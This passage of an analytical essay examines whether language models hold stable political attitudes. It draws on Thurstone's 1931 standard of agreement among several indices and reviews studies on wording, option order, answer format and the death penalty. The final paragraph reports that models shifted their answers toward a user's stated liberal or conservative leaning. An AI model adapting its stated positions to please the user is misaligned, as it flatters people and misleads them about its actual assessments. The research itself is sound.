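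They found a larger difference, 1.14 points, when the question contained a political premise. This figure is harder to interpret because, in the multiple-choice version, the model rated one statement favouring each side, and the researchers reversed the score for one of them. A model that answers "agree" (4) to both would get scores of 4 and 2, which looks like a large change of position but could come from a habit of agreeing.

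Other recent work suggests that larger models' answers change less when the prompt is reworded. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on parliamentary motions under several wordings of the prompt. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the overall ideological pattern held under every wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and likewise finds larger models more robust but still sensitive to paraphrase.

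Even when answers to two wordings of a test are highly correlated, a conclusion drawn from one wording may not hold for the other. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official Political Compass Test with a paraphrased one in English, Spanish and French. Answers to the two versions had correlations between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model and language. Yet changing the language moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 2.1 points on the official version and by almost nothing on the paraphrased one.

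The order and format of the answer options also affect what models choose. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models from 2024 and early 2025 survey questions from 15 countries, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of a phrase. The average shift was often larger than the typical difference between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an average difference of about 0.20 from reversing the options, but in a model with only 3.5 billion parameters.

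The answer format can also change how strong an opinion appears when the opinion itself hasn't changed. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models judged whether someone in a story had acted wrongly. Scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale or the other in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for fixed labels in a single order. Averaging over both orders produced more scores in between. A middling score may therefore combine two opposite verdicts. For example, a model that supports abolishing capital punishment in one order and opposes it in the other would appear moderate.

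### Several indices of one attitude

In his 1931 address, Thurstone proposed a standard for such cases, where a person's words and actions are both indices of an attitude. He wrote that "Truth consists only in the relative consistency of the several indices", and that a researcher may treat an attitude as a trait only as far as its indices agree. He compared this to measuring a glass paperweight's volume first from its dimensions and then from the water it displaces.

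Thurstone did not expect people's attitudes and actions to agree perfectly. People who voted for prohibition had markedly different attitude scores from those who voted against it, although some supporters of prohibition drank. A colleague, Mr. Rosander, was building a scale by asking people what they would do in particular situations, such as a Black man attending a service at their all-white church. Thurstone expected its results to agree closely with those of scales built from statements. For language models, writing tasks are the nearest equivalent to Rosander's situations, because the model has to do something instead of reporting a view.

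Models come closest to this standard on the general direction of their politics. Human raters saw a left-leaning slant in most of the answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected. IssueBench placed its models closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues. Mazeika and colleagues mapped models by their policy choices, and the models clustered together. The map's main dimension separated left from right, and the researchers consider the result consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across different questionnaires.

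This agreement is some evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. Raters can react to an angry or cautious tone, which an answer of "A" or "B" doesn't have. Agreement among several multiple-choice questionnaires would be weaker evidence, since a model's habit of agreeing could affect them all similarly.

However, a model's general political lean doesn't reveal its position on a particular issue. It is an especially poor guide to capital punishment, where views barely followed the liberal-conservative divide in Stray and colleagues' data. The models' consistent opposition to the death penalty in IssueBench is better evidence, but it comes from only one kind of measure. All eight IssueBench models are also listed among those used in *Utility Engineering*, so a researcher could check whether the models that write against the death penalty also rank abolition above leaving the law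 unchanged.

Agreement between models can't replace agreement between indices. The models in IssueBench were strikingly similar, the large models in the stereotype study ranked groups in nearly the same order, and Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. If the models were trained on much the same text, they may share a response to a loaded word as easily as they share a position.

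Models fall furthest short of the standard on strength. Thurstone's five questions about nationalities all produced the same order, but rewording can double a model's score on the political compass, and removing a neutral option can produce a ranking where the model had expressed no preference. Individual positions also fail when rewording reverses them. This happened to GPT-3.5 on more than a third of the compass propositions and to the newer closed models on about one pair in 25. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts any contradiction among ten phrasings and the second compares only two versions of a question.

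### Bad instruments or no stance?

A model's answers may be unstable because the questionnaire is faulty, even if the model has stable preferences. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some circumstances, and say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that the model gave the same answer to some propositions under every phrasing, but seemed to draw from a range of opinions on others.

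The best evidence that the instrument is at fault comes from Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They had models choose between pairs of policies while role-playing as real people in Chile, France and Brazil, so the choices don't show the models' own positions. The profiles gave each person's place on a left-right scale as a number, without explaining the scale. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers added labels identifying which end was the extreme left and which the extreme right.

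The labels changed between 20.5 and 28.1 per cent of the choices. In Chile, they also reversed the political pattern. The correlation between how policies divided left from right among real Chileans and among the model's imitations rose from −0.44 to 0.41. The model may have applied the scale backwards at first, but someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that it had learned nothing about Chilean politics.

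GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on many of the political compass's abstract propositions, but its votes on parliamentary motions were highly stable. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but a concrete motion also leaves less room for interpretation than a proposition such as "all authority should be questioned".

The labels Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added made the political pattern more accurate, but the choices remained unstable. Without the labels, swapping the order of the two policies changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of choices across the three models they tested this way. With the labels, it changed 25.5 per cent of Qwen's choices in Chile, 37.5 per cent in France and 43.1 per cent in Brazil.

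Averaging over both orders can remove an order effect, but loaded vocabulary has no such natural balance, so a researcher has to decide which wordings to include and in what proportion. Suppose a model's answers average 3.3 with one side's terms and 2.56 with the other's, where 3 is neutral. An equal mixture gives 2.93, but if three quarters of the questions use the first side's terms, the average is 3.12 and the model appears to have changed sides.

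Some changes in a model's answers can't be blamed on a faulty instrument. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the questions the same and added a short biography of the user. When the biography said the user was liberal, every model with enough data gave more liberal answers, and when it said the user was conservative, they gave more conservative ones. Thurstone treated this kind of courtesy in people as a gap between the opinion they express and the attitude behind it. It isn't clear that a model has a fixed position behind its courtesy. If its answers on the death penalty keep moving towards whatever the user seems to believe, its stable trait is the tendency to adapt, and a single scale value would misdescribe it however carefully the researcher worded the question.
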